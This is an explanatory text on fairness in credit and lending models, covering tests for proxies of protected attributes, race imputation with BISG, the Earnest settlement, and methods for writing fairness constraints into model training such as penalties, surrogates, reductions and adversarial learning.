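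Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, built an artificial input to show how badly an average can mislead. The correlation between the input and membership in a group was only 0.02, although members made up 83% of the people in one narrow band near the middle of the input's range and 13% of everyone else. In the 1994 census data, mutual information misleads in the other direction. Being born in the United States scores higher than being born in China as a sign of Asian or Pacific Islander race, although only 1% of the US-born people in the data belong to that group, compared with 98% of those born in China. The US-born category scores well because it is large and makes membership less likely.

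### Predicting the group from the inputs

A stronger test is to train a model to guess the protected attribute from all the other inputs. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) connected the accuracy of such a guess to the four-fifths rule in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They measured accuracy by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates in the two groups and is 50% for random guessing.

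Suppose a lender approves 40% of a minority group and 50% of the majority, so that the adverse impact ratio is exactly 0.8. Someone who saw only the decisions could guess that everyone approved belongs to the majority and everyone refused to the minority. This guess would be wrong for 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, a balanced error rate of 45%. An unequal set of decisions therefore always gives away some information about group. It follows that if no model can guess the group from the inputs with an error of 45% or less, no lender that approves 40% of the minority on the basis of those inputs can have a ratio of 0.8 or below. In general, where β is the share of the minority that the lender approves, the threshold is

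1/2 − β/8

Feldman's team tried this on records of firefighters' promotion exams, German credit applications and the census data, using three learning algorithms. No version of the data that passed the test led to a ratio much below 0.8.

The guarantee weakens when approvals are rare, because the threshold then approaches 50%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a decision rule can have a balanced error rate arbitrarily close to 50% and still have a severe disparate impact. For example, if a lender approved one in a thousand majority applicants and no minority applicants, the ratio of minority to majority approval rates would be zero, but guessing group from its decisions would have a balanced error rate of 49.95%. The guarantee also depends on having the best possible guesser. If a designer's model fails to predict the group, a better model might still succeed. Feldman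 and colleagues see an advantage in this dependence, because algorithms that are better at exploiting subtle links also make the test more sensitive.

The larger problem for a modern lender is that the test gives a single result for all the inputs together. Weak signals add up, so any large set of inputs is likely to fail. The result does not show which inputs to change or whether the lending model relies on them.

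To get more detail, Relman Colfax trained simple, readable models to predict race and national origin from Upstart's inputs, then ranked the inputs by importance. Random guessing in proportion to group sizes gave an F1 score of 0.434, and two of the models reached 0.495 and 0.480. No input scored above 0.1 on the firm's measure of importance, and the firm would have investigated further at 0.3. It concluded that the individual inputs were not strong predictors of race or national origin.

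That conclusion is narrow. Many of the inputs overlapped, so the firm also condensed them into summary variables. It had to discard about 200 of the most informative ones before the prediction was no better than random guessing. The firm took this as evidence that no single summary variable was a strong predictor, but many weak signals adding up would produce the same result. The firm acknowledged that it could not rule out proxies, because a model like Upstart's combines inputs internally in ways that its method could not examine.

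### Does the input still predict within a group?

None of these tests shows why an input is useful, which is what matters in Prince and Schwarcz's account of proxies. Economists at the Federal Reserve proposed a test that does, using a "demographically neutral" model in which an input's link with race cannot add to its predictive power. An input that predicts default only because it stands in for race should stop predicting default in that model.

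One approach is to fit the model to a single group, such as white applicants, so that an input cannot improve predictions by separating white applicants from Black ones. Relman Colfax planned to retrain Upstart's model on white applicants only and then on non-white applicants only, each time with and without any inputs it flagged. If those inputs added nothing in either group, their usefulness in the full model probably came from their correlation with race. The firm flagged no inputs, so it never ran this test. In the earlier example of credit history and age, the test would distinguish world 1, where a short history is only a sign of youth, from world 2, where it predicts default at any age.

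In *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (2012), Avery, Brevoort and Canner tested credit history scores using a national sample of credit records combined with demographic data. They found no evidence of disparate impact by race or sex, but limited disparate impact by age. Inputs related to credit history seemed to lower the scores of older people and raise those of younger people. An earlier Federal Reserve report to Congress had found that inputs measuring the length of a credit history were highly correlated with age, and many of its readers would probably have guessed that these inputs put the young at a disadvantage.

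The within-group test relies on the label being right. In the hospital software that used cost to stand for illness, an input could pass by predicting cost among both Black and white patients, even though using cost was the source of the bias. Sharma objects that the result also depends on the task. An input that reveals sex almost perfectly will pass if it improves the prediction beyond what sex alone provides. An economist may accept that, but a court considering direct discrimination would still ask how closely the input is linked to sex.

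### A threshold that allows for group size

Sharma's paper proposes a "distributional proxy test", which looks for the most revealing part of an input instead of averaging over all of it. Sharma works for Upstart, which funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods, and has applied for patents covering some of them.

To apply the test, a designer chooses one protected group and divides an input's values into regions. For a category such as country of birth, each value is a region. For a number such as income, the regions might be ten bands with equal numbers of people. The designer then calculates the group's share of the people in each region and flags the input if the highest share reaches a threshold T.

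A single threshold for every group would be unfair to small ones. A region in which 95% of people are men is not very surprising, since half the population is male. But if a group makes up 3% of the population, a region in which it makes up even 40% is highly revealing. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence, B, which is how many times more common a region's values are among members of the group than among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person in the region belongs to the group are B times the odds in the population. If π is the group's share of the population, the threshold is

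T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

| Group's share of population (π) | Threshold when B = 19 | B needed to reach a fixed 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.7% | 4.75 |
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 20% | 82.6% | 76 |
| 3% | 37% | 614 |

Suppose 300 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and 100 applicants share a certain value of an input, 37 of them from the minority. That value is 19 times as common in the minority (37 of 300, or 12.3%) as among everyone else (63 of 9,700, or 0.65%), so the test flags the input. A fixed threshold of 95% would not have flagged it, because at least 95 of the 100 would have had to belong to the minority.

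The highest share also depends on the size of the regions, ranging from π when one region covers everybody to 100% when each person has their own region. Small regions reveal small pockets but produce more false alarms, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval for each share instead of the share itself.

In the artificial data, the test gave similar results for differently shaped proxies. Sharma created three inputs with B = 19 for a group that was 20% of the population. In the first, the group's share rose smoothly with the input. In the second, the group was concentrated in a narrow band, and in the third, in a value that only 1% of people had. The test's measure averaged 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, while the correlations were 0.57, 0.02 and 0.16. However, all three averages were below the threshold of 0.826,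 so the test tends to miss proxies that are at the limit.

On the census data, with B again at 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men, "wife" and work in private households as proxies for women, and several countries of birth as proxies for race. One of these countries was the Dominican Republic, because 20% of the people born there were in the racial category "other", compared with less than 1% of the whole dataset. The test flagged this link because it requires equal evidence for every group, but the link is much weaker than the near-deterministic one that European courts look for in direct discrimination.

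The result depends heavily on B, which the organisation chooses for itself. Sharma suggests using inputs that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as a guide, and setting two thresholds to sort inputs into high, medium and low risk, much as some lenders keep red, yellow and green lists. The danger is that an organisation will set B just high enough to clear the inputs it already uses.

Testing inputs one at a time also cannot catch complex proxies. In the earlier example of ten weak facts, each has a B of 1.5 and would easily pass, but if eight are true of one person, their combined B is 1.5⁸, or about 26. Testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, because 100 inputs make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and fewer people share each combination of values. Sharma accepts this limit and leaves complex proxies to tests of the model's outcomes. The Upstart review shows why those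 tests are needed, because by 2024 Relman Colfax had found lower approval rates for Black applicants but no quantitative evidence that any input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age.

### Testing without recorded groups

Many companies and government agencies do not record race, so they estimate it. The best-known method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their address. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group A. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 4% of group A and 1% of group B. The surname gives odds of 30 to 70 that the applicant belongs to group A, and the address multiplies those odds by four, so the probability is about 63%.

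These probabilities let an organisation test its models without asking anyone their race. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to build a system that uses a form of BISG to measure and reduce racial differences in who sees advertisements. The agreement settled a lawsuit by the US housing department. Researchers have also used BISG to study whether the US tax authority audits some racial groups more than others.

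Imputed group membership makes proxies harder to detect. Sharma gives the example of an estimator that assigns a probability of 90% to every member of a group and 10% to everyone else. A region where the group's true share is 95% will then appear to have a share of 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), which is below the threshold for a group that is half the population. Lowering the threshold to 86% corrects for this only if the estimator is equally accurate in every region of the input, which is not the case for an input that the estimator itself uses. BISG uses location to estimate race, so it is a poor tool for testing postcodes, the most familiar proxy. Errors of this kind may also partly explain why Upstart's inputs seemed to predict race so weakly, since Relman Colfax used BISG for its race labels.

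Estimates of the gap between groups are distorted too. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants who each have an 80% probability of belonging to group A and 1,000 who each have a 20% probability, with the rest belonging to group B. These probabilities are accurate. The lender approves 50% of group A and 70% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points, so it approves 54% of the first set of applicants and 66% of the second. An auditor who counts each person as partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities, will estimate approval rates of 56.4% for A and 63.6% for B. The estimated gap is 7.2 points, little more than a third of the true gap.

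The auditor could instead calculate how steeply approval falls as the estimated probability rises. Here it falls by 12 points as the probability rises by 60 points, so going from 0% to 100% would give the correct gap of 20 points. But this method overestimates the gap if the lender also treats people worse for living in a neighbourhood associated with group A, whichever group they belong to. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, when the two errors run in these directions, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The auditor can check whether the conditions hold using a small sample of people whose group is known. On voting records and the COMPAS data, the resulting range was up to 5.5 times narrower than the range from earlier methods.

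Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, warn against turning the probabilities into yes-or-no labels, because even the most accurate labels possible can badly distort an audit. They propose training the estimator to be right on average among the people a model might select or misjudge. It doesn't have to identify each person's group correctly. Being right on average is much easier, and is sometimes possible even when race is hard to predict.

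An organisation can also use substitute groups to correct a model, though with less success. *Proxy Fairness* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2018) describes a test on a system meant to recommend small, medium and large local businesses in the right proportions. Adjusting the system using the number of photos users had posted of each business, as a substitute for its size, reduced the average error in these proportions from 9.3 to 6.6 percentage points. Using actual business sizes reduced it to 0.3. The paper also shows that if the substitute groups match the real ones poorly, the correction can make the model both less fair and less accurate.

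### What to do with a flagged input

A lender can respond to a dangerous proxy by removing it from the model's inputs. If the input is useful only because it reveals group membership, the lender loses only the accuracy that came from sorting people by group. More often, the input is also relevant to the decision. Legal scholars quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that withholding such inputs often removes criteria that clearly and justifiably bear on the outcome. Removal may also achieve little. Many of Upstart's inputs were nearly copies of one another, so a model that lost one could have recovered most of the information from the rest.

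A designer can instead alter the input so that it reveals less. If the length of a credit history could reveal age, the designer could cap it at, say, ten years. The capped length would still distinguish a new borrower from an established one, but not a 45-year-old from a 70-year-old.

Feldman and colleagues developed a more thorough method that replaces each value according to the person's rank within their own group. In their invented example, women average 550 on a test and men 400, and the women's scores are more spread out. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 rank equally high in their own groups, so both receive a repaired score of 625. After the repair, the two groups have identical distributions, so the score alone cannot be used to infer sex. People keep their order within each group, so a model can still identify the highest scorers in each.

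The repair reduced the data's usefulness by widely varying amounts. Feldman's team measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate for the outcome. A full repair by sex lowered it from about 74% to 72% on the census data, but a full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50% on the German credit data, no better than chance. The team repaired each input separately, so combinations of inputs could still differ between groups. The method also requires the designer to know each person's group, which brings it close to disparate treatment.

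Ranking people within schools or neighbourhoods avoids recording anyone's race. Feldman and colleagues point to the Texas rule that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the state university. Upstart similarly adjusted graduates' incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial minority, so that the average for these colleges matched that of other colleges. If a college's graduates earned 10% more than the average for its own category, the model treated it as 10% above average overall.

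Sharma's feature adjuster, a second model, automates this kind of alteration. It uses a person's other inputs to calculate a correction, which it adds to the flagged input. It is trained to minimise both the highest share that the protected group reaches in any region of the corrected input and the size of the corrections. The developers need group data, recorded or imputed, to train the adjuster, but not to score new applicants.

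Sharma tested the adjuster on 2018 census data from California, with education as the flagged input and income above $50,000 as the outcome. People without a high-school diploma were disproportionately likely to be in the racial category "some other race". The test flagged education only because Sharma set B at 3, and education would have passed with B at 19. Removing education reduced the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. With a moderate penalty on the size of corrections, one version of the adjuster cut that racial group's highest share from 29% to 16%, compared with 12% in the population, and kept 77% of the accuracy that removal would have lost. Adding random noise did worse, because education was no longer useful by the time the share had fallen to 20%.

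The adjusted input may be less safe than these figures imply, because the correction depends only on inputs that the income model also receives. A sufficiently flexible model could learn to subtract the correction and recover the original value. The adjusted input reveals less about race by itself, but the model may still have just as much information about anyone's race as before. Sharma does not claim that an adjusted input complies with discrimination law.

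A lender may also keep a flagged input and write down why. This is most convincing when the input still predicts repayment within each group and no input that reveals less about group membership predicts it as well. Credit scores are the usual example. They differ between racial groups, but lenders and regulators have long accepted them. The written reason is of little use unless someone with the authority to reject the input reads it.

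If the problem is the label, as it was in the hospital software, none of these responses will help much, and the designer should change what the model predicts.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included a failure to test its models' inputs (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on them.

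The settlement text, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, focuses on the cohort default rate, which the US Department of Education calculates for each college from the share of its former students who default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used this rate to award points towards an applicant's score, and a higher score brought a better interest rate. An applicant with a good income and a clean payment record could lose points because former students of the same college had defaulted. According to the Attorney General, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to lose points than white applicants.

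The Attorney General alleged disparate impact, which can occur even if the input does not reveal anyone's race. A college's default rate might well pass a test like Sharma's, since students of every race attend colleges with high rates. Comparing the points applicants in each group received, using imputed race if necessary, would have shown the difference. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement does not give the size of the gap, so it is not possible to judge how serious the effect was.

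Earnest's policy required employees to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the Attorney General said that the officer never received a certification. The state also alleged that Earnest had designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions, some of which had depended on underwriters' personal judgement. Removing an input from that model would not have been enough, because the label recorded the decisions that the state considered unfair.

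Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model, and it must test its lending models for fairness every year. In 2020, U.S. Senate Democrats had questioned Earnest, Upstart and other companies about their use of education data. Upstart kept information about colleges but altered it.

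## How is a fairness constraint written into training?

A fairness constraint acts directly on a model's outcomes, which can be unfair even when each input has been cleared, as the Upstart review showed. The designer chooses a criterion, measures how far the model is from meeting it, and makes that measurement part of what the training algorithm optimises.

Ordinary training looks for the formula with the smallest average error on past cases. If θ stands for the formula's adjustable numbers (its weights), xᵢ for the inputs of case i and yᵢ for its label, the algorithm solves

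minimise L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss ℓ grows as the score f_θ(xᵢ) moves away from the label. Most algorithms do this by gradient descent: they calculate which small change in the weights would reduce L fastest, make that change, and repeat. Nothing in L refers to groups, so an improvement for the majority can outweigh a larger deterioration for a minority.

### A penalty or a limit

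Let g(θ) be the gap between groups, such as the difference in selection rates. A designer can add the gap to the loss with a weight c:

minimise L(θ) + c · g(θ)

Or the designer can set a limit ε and rule out every model that exceeds it:

minimise L(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ε

The penalty is easier to use, because standard software can minimise a single sum. But Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable. The designer cannot tell from the weight c how large the final gap will be, and so has to train a model, measure the gap, change c and train again. In one example, shrinking a neural network to half its size this way took seven full training runs. In another, a model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the penalty weights the researchers tried hit the target,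 but a method that adjusted the weight during training hit it under a wide range of settings.

A limit is also easier to audit. A lender that raises ε from five percentage points to eight has clearly loosened the limit, whereas a small cut in c looks like routine tuning.

Sometimes no penalty weight will select the model that the designer wants. Suppose a lender can choose between three models:

| | Error rate | Gap in selection rates |
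|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10% | 20 points |
| Model Q | 16% | 10 points |
| Model R | 20% | 0 points |

With a limit of 10 points, Q is the best choice. But under a penalty, Q beats P only if c is above 0.6 and beats R only if c is below 0.4, so no value of c selects Q. A penalty cannot rule out the best choice in this way when the loss and the gap are both convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the weights, but in neural networks they rarely are. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a preference rather than a requirement, and that problems with hard limits can be difficult to solve.

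### Why selection rates are hard to optimise

A selection rate is hard to use with gradient descent because it is a count of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a score of 0.50 or more. If a small change in the weights moves one applicant's score from 0.47 to 0.48, no decision changes. Among 1,000 applicants, the selection rate stays the same until someone's score crosses 0.50, and then it jumps by a tenth of a percentage point. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for adjusting the weights, so designers usually train on a smooth substitute for the rate, called a surrogate.

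Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, replace each decision with the applicant's distance d from the decision boundary, which is positive on the approval side and negative on the refusal side. If z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and z̄ is its average, they require

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d_θ(xᵢ) ≤ c

where c is now the limit. The quantity in the middle is the covariance between group and distance, and it is positive if members of the group tend to be further towards approval. For simple models such as logistic regression the constraint is convex, so a solver can reliably find the most accurate model that meets it. The model needs each person's group during training only.

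Zafar and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 artificial cases. Without a constraint, the model was 87% accurate and accepted 33% of one group and 74% of the other. A moderate limit brought the acceptance rates to 44% and 62%, with 82% accuracy. A tighter one brought them to 50% and 51%, with 74% accuracy. The method can also minimise the covariance while keeping the loss within a chosen percentage of its lowest possible value. An employer that legitimately needs a certain level of accuracy could use this version to find the model with the least covariance at that level.

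However, the constraint controls only the average distance in each group, not the share of people above the boundary. Suppose each group has five applicants. In group A, four are one unit below the boundary and one is four units above it. In group B, four are one unit above and one is four units below. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the lender approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) points out that the decision threshold does not appear in the constraint. If the lender raised the boundary by two units, it would approve one applicant from group A and none from group B, and the covariance would still be zero.

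Zafar's team call the covariance a proxy for this reason. It can also be wrong in the other direction, because two groups with equal approval rates will have a non-zero covariance if the approved members of one group are much further above the boundary than those of the other.

### A closer stand-in

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, replace the distance with an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. One such curve is the sigmoid,

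σ(αt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αt))

where t is the distance from the threshold and α sets the steepness. An applicant far above the threshold counts as about 1, however far above it they are, so one extreme case can no longer offset four ordinary ones. The researchers prove that if every applicant's value is within γ of either 0 or 1, and the gap calculated from these values is at most ε, then the true gap is at most ε + γ. Steepness is therefore important. At a distance of 0.1, the sigmoid is 0.52 when α is 1, which is barely a decision at all, but 0.99 when α is 50. The drawback is that the problem is no longer convex, so the solver may settle on a model that is not the best available.

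Khatti and colleagues tested this on census incomes and law school records with various minimum adverse impact ratios. The models fell well short of the required ratio with the shallow sigmoid but matched it closely with α at 50. When the researchers used a penalty instead, increasing it sometimes made the law school model less fair. The comparison was not exact, because the penalty applied to the squared difference between selection rates and the limit applied to their ratio.

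One of their results shows that a model can meet fairness limits without being useful. With only a minimum ratio of 0.8, the model was 81.4% accurate on the census data. Adding a limit on a second measure of unfairness reduced this to 75.7%. About 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everybody would have been about as accurate. The model with both limits was 69% accurate for men and 89% for women, which is also within about a point of the accuracy from predicting a low income for everybody. It probably met both limits by predicting a high income for hardly anyone.

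### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to constrain the actual yes-or-no rates. Their method repeatedly runs an existing training algorithm, which only needs to accept different penalties for different mistakes. The method works for demographic parity and equalized odds, but not for calibration or equal precision. Those two criteria compare people who received the same score or decision, so the people being compared would change whenever the model did.

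The method starts from the Lagrangian, an expression that turns each limit into a price:

error + Σ λₖ · (vₖ − εₖ)

Here vₖ is a measured difference, such as group A's flag rate minus the overall flag rate, εₖ is the most the designer will allow, and λₖ, called a multiplier, sets how heavily exceeding that limit counts against the model. This resembles a penalty, except that the multipliers change during training. Training is a game between two procedures. The first finds the model with the lowest total under the current multipliers. The second then raises the multiplier for any limit the model exceeds and lowers it where the model is below the limit. The rounds continue until neither procedure could improve its result by more than a small preset amount.

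Each of the learner's turns is ordinary training with altered costs. Take the lender from the earlier example, whose model flags likely defaulters. The two groups are equally large and group A's flag rate is too high, so the price-setter puts a multiplier of 0.1 on group A. For demographic parity, the amount added to the cost of flagging a member of group a is

δₐ = λₐ/pₐ − (sum of all groups' multipliers)

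where pₐ is the group's share of the population. For group A this is 0.1/0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1, and for group B it is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. A mistake used to cost 1 and a correct decision nothing. The new costs are:

| | Cost of flagging | Cost of approving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, defaulted | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Group A, repaid | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Group B, defaulted | −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Group B, repaid | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

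Only the differences affect the learner's choice, so the training algorithm can use them as weights. In group A, good borrowers now count for more than defaulters, and in group B they count for less.

For an applicant whose probability of default is q, the expected loss is (1 − q) + δ from flagging and q from approving. Approval has the lower expected loss when q is below (1 + δ)/2. Without the multiplier, the lender would approve anyone with a default risk below 0.50. With it, the cut-off rises to 0.55 for group A and falls to 0.45 for group B.

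Whether a multiplier of 0.1 is enough depends on how the applicants' risks are spread. Suppose default risks are spread evenly from 20% to 100% in group A and from 0% to 80% in group B. With a cut-off of 0.50 for everyone, the lender flags 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B. A multiplier of 0.1 narrows this gap from 25 percentage points to 12.5. The training algorithm then raises the multiplier further. At 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.60 for group A and 0.40 for group B, and the lender flags half of each group.

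The method outputs the models from all the rounds, and the lender picks one at random for each decision. The original lender example shows why this can be necessary. Its model divides group A into 500 people with a default risk of 80% and 500 with a risk of 20%. It flags 20% of group B, so for equal rates it could flag only 200 of the 500 high-risk people in group A, but it has no information to distinguish between them. When the multiplier reaches 0.6, the cut-off for group A is 0.80, and the training objective has the same value whether the model flags or approves these 500 people. If the lender uses a model that flags all of them for 40% of its decisions and a model that flags none of them for the other 60%, the flag rate is 20% in both groups.

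Choosing at random between models can also give better results than any single model. Using models P and R from the earlier table with equal probability gives an error rate of 15% and a gap of 10 points, which is better than model Q. But two applicants with identical files may then receive opposite decisions, which a lender would find hard to explain to the one it refused. For organisations that need a single model, Agarwal and colleagues suggest training one model for each of a range of fixed multipliers and choosing among them. With two groups and demographic parity, only one number varies, because the two cost adjustments, weighted by group size, must cancel out. With four groups and equalized odds, six numbers vary, which is too many to search.

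The researchers compared their method with three others on census incomes, COMPAS, American law graduates' bar exam results and a Dutch census, holding back a quarter of each dataset for testing. Their method matched or beat the others throughout, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Nearly all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where errors rose more. Setting separate cut-offs after training also brought the disparity close to zero, but sometimes caused more errors.

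### When the model cannot see the group

The cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.45 require the lender to know each applicant's group. Often it may not use that information in a decision, and whether it may use it even in training is open to legal doubt. If it trains with group data but leaves the group out of the inputs, the altered costs still apply to past cases, but the model must treat people with the same inputs alike. The adjustments for groups A and B are then averaged over everyone who shares those inputs. If the inputs x imply a probability p(x) that a person belongs to group A, the cut-off is

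(1 + 0.1 × (2p(x) − 1)) / 2

It is 0.55 for someone certain to belong to group A, 0.50 for someone equally likely to belong to either group, and about 0.53 for the applicant in the earlier example whose ten facts implied a probability of 84%.

The constrained model therefore uses proxies to determine who gets the more lenient cut-off. A member of group B whose file looks typical of group A benefits from it, while a member of group A with an atypical file does not. If the designer has already removed every proxy, the model cannot make this adjustment.

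Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extend this rule to decisions with more than two possible outcomes. Under demographic parity, the most accurate model that meets the limit gives each outcome i the value

βᵢ(x) = ηᵢ(x) + Σ λᵢ,ₐ · (1 − pₐ(x)/ωₐ)

and chooses the outcome with the highest value. Here ηᵢ(x) is the probability that outcome i is correct, pₐ(x) is the probability that the person belongs to group a, and ωₐ is that group's share of the population. The sum runs over the groups.

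Suppose a lender's model sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk, and puts too few members of group A in the low band. Groups A and B are the same size, and the multiplier for group A and the low band is −0.05. One applicant's probabilities are 0.34 for low risk, 0.36 for medium and 0.30 for high. If she is known to belong to group A, her value for low risk rises to 0.39 and she moves into the low band. If she is known to belong to group B, it falls to 0.29 and she stays in the medium band.

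The researchers' training method, OptFair, alternates between fitting the model and adjusting the multipliers, much like the reductions method. They tested it on four datasets, three of which had at least four possible outcomes. Overall, it balanced accuracy and fairness better than four other training methods. Unusually, enforcing equalized odds on the census data made the model more accurate. Correcting the model after training generally brought no further benefit. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities in it are correct, and in practice a model has to estimate them. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their criteria may miss harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

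### Training against an adversary

Another approach is to train two models against each other. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, pair the main model, or predictor, with an adversary that predicts each person's group from the predictor's score. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so the score helps only if it adds information about group that the label lacks. If even the best possible adversary predicts group no better with the score than without it, the predictor meets the criterion.

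At each step, the training algorithm moves the predictor's weights in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

where L_P is the predictor's loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and ∇ marks the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The middle term removes any part of the step that would help the adversary. The last term pushes the adversary's loss up, with a force set by α.

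In a small artificial example, the predictor takes as inputs a person's group r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy test result u that averages one point higher in group 1. Ordinary training gives a score based on 0.7u + 0.7r. With the adversary, the score is based on 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, and the negative weight on r cancels group 1's average advantage on the test. This correction can be exact only because the predictor has r as an input.

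The researchers also trained a model to predict high incomes from census data, with equalized odds for men and women as the goal.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between the sexes were not statistically significant, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the false negative rates became equal almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men.

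The method is hard to get working. The mathematical guarantee assumes that both models settle, but training each one changes the problem the other is being trained to solve. In the census experiment, early versions came closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and the researchers had to increase α steadily while shrinking the predictor's steps. They warn that with the wrong settings training quickly diverges, meaning that the weights never settle.

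Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, describe similar instability in models that process language. They also note that a new adversary trained afterwards can generally still recover the private information. One adversary's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone, and designers should test the finished model with a new adversary. Han and colleagues got more stable training and less bias by using several adversaries that had to rely on different signals.

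### Constraints for overlapping subgroups

A model can satisfy a constraint for race and another for sex and still treat people very unequally. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a population divided equally by race and sex in which a model makes these decisions:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% approved | 0% approved | 50% approved |
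| White | 0% approved | 100% approved | 50% approved |
| Both races | 50% approved | 50% approved | 50% approved |

The totals for each race and each sex are equal, but the model refuses every Black woman and every white man. Less extreme versions occur in practice. The 2026 survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites experiments from 2019 in which common methods often met the constraint for each attribute but left substantial differences between combinations of attributes.

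With two attributes, a designer can add a constraint for each combination, as Zafar and colleagues suggest. But the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no attribute, and 18 attributes make 262,144. A designer also can't demand equality for every possible set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups defined by a simple rule about protected attributes.

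They prove that even checking a finished model for unfairness to such subgroups is as hard as agnostic learning, which means finding the best simple rule for data that no rule fits perfectly. No known fast method is guaranteed to solve this problem in every case. In practice, though, ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules, so an auditor can use one of these algorithms to look for the rule that best predicts the model's decisions or mistakes from protected attributes. The rule picks out the subgroup that has grounds for complaint.

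To train a fair model, the researchers set up a game like the one in the reductions method, with an auditor in place of the price-setter. In each round, the auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation, and the learner responds to the violations found so far. They tested this on data about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes. The resulting model had approximately equal false positive rates across every subgroup that a weighted sum of those attributes could define, and its predictions were still useful. The protection is weaker for small subgroups because the measure multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. For example, a 30-point gap for 1% of people counts the same as a 0.3-point gap for everyone.

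Neural networks make the problem harder. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of test problems built from US census data. The data allow up to 5.7 billion subgroups to be defined, most of which must be empty because that is many times the US population. The researchers found no standard method for training a neural network under such constraints, and no algorithm that is guaranteed to work in general. Their constraints compare the groups' average losses, not their selection rates, so a model that meets them may still select the groups at different rates.

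### Does the constraint hold for new people?

A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data, because the training algorithm fits the accidents of the sample as well as its real patterns. Models usually make more mistakes on new cases for the same reason. The problem is worst for small groups. If the true selection rate is 50%, the rate in a random sample of 10,000 people will typically be off by half a percentage point, and in a sample of 100 people by five points. In the guarantees that Agarwal and colleagues prove for their method, the possible error in a group's constraint likewise shrinks only with the square root of the group's size for most kinds of model.

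Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, propose splitting the training data in half. They fit the model's weights to one half and set the multipliers by checking the constraints on the other. A complex model can memorise the half it is fitted to, but that does not help it meet the constraints on the other half. They compared this method with using all the data for both purposes, averaging the results over 100 random splits. In the table, the violation is how far the worst-affected constraint exceeded its limit on new data, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

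| | Violation, all data for both | Violation, data divided | Error, all data for both | Error, data divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in communities | 0.022 | none | 17.3% | 19.9% |
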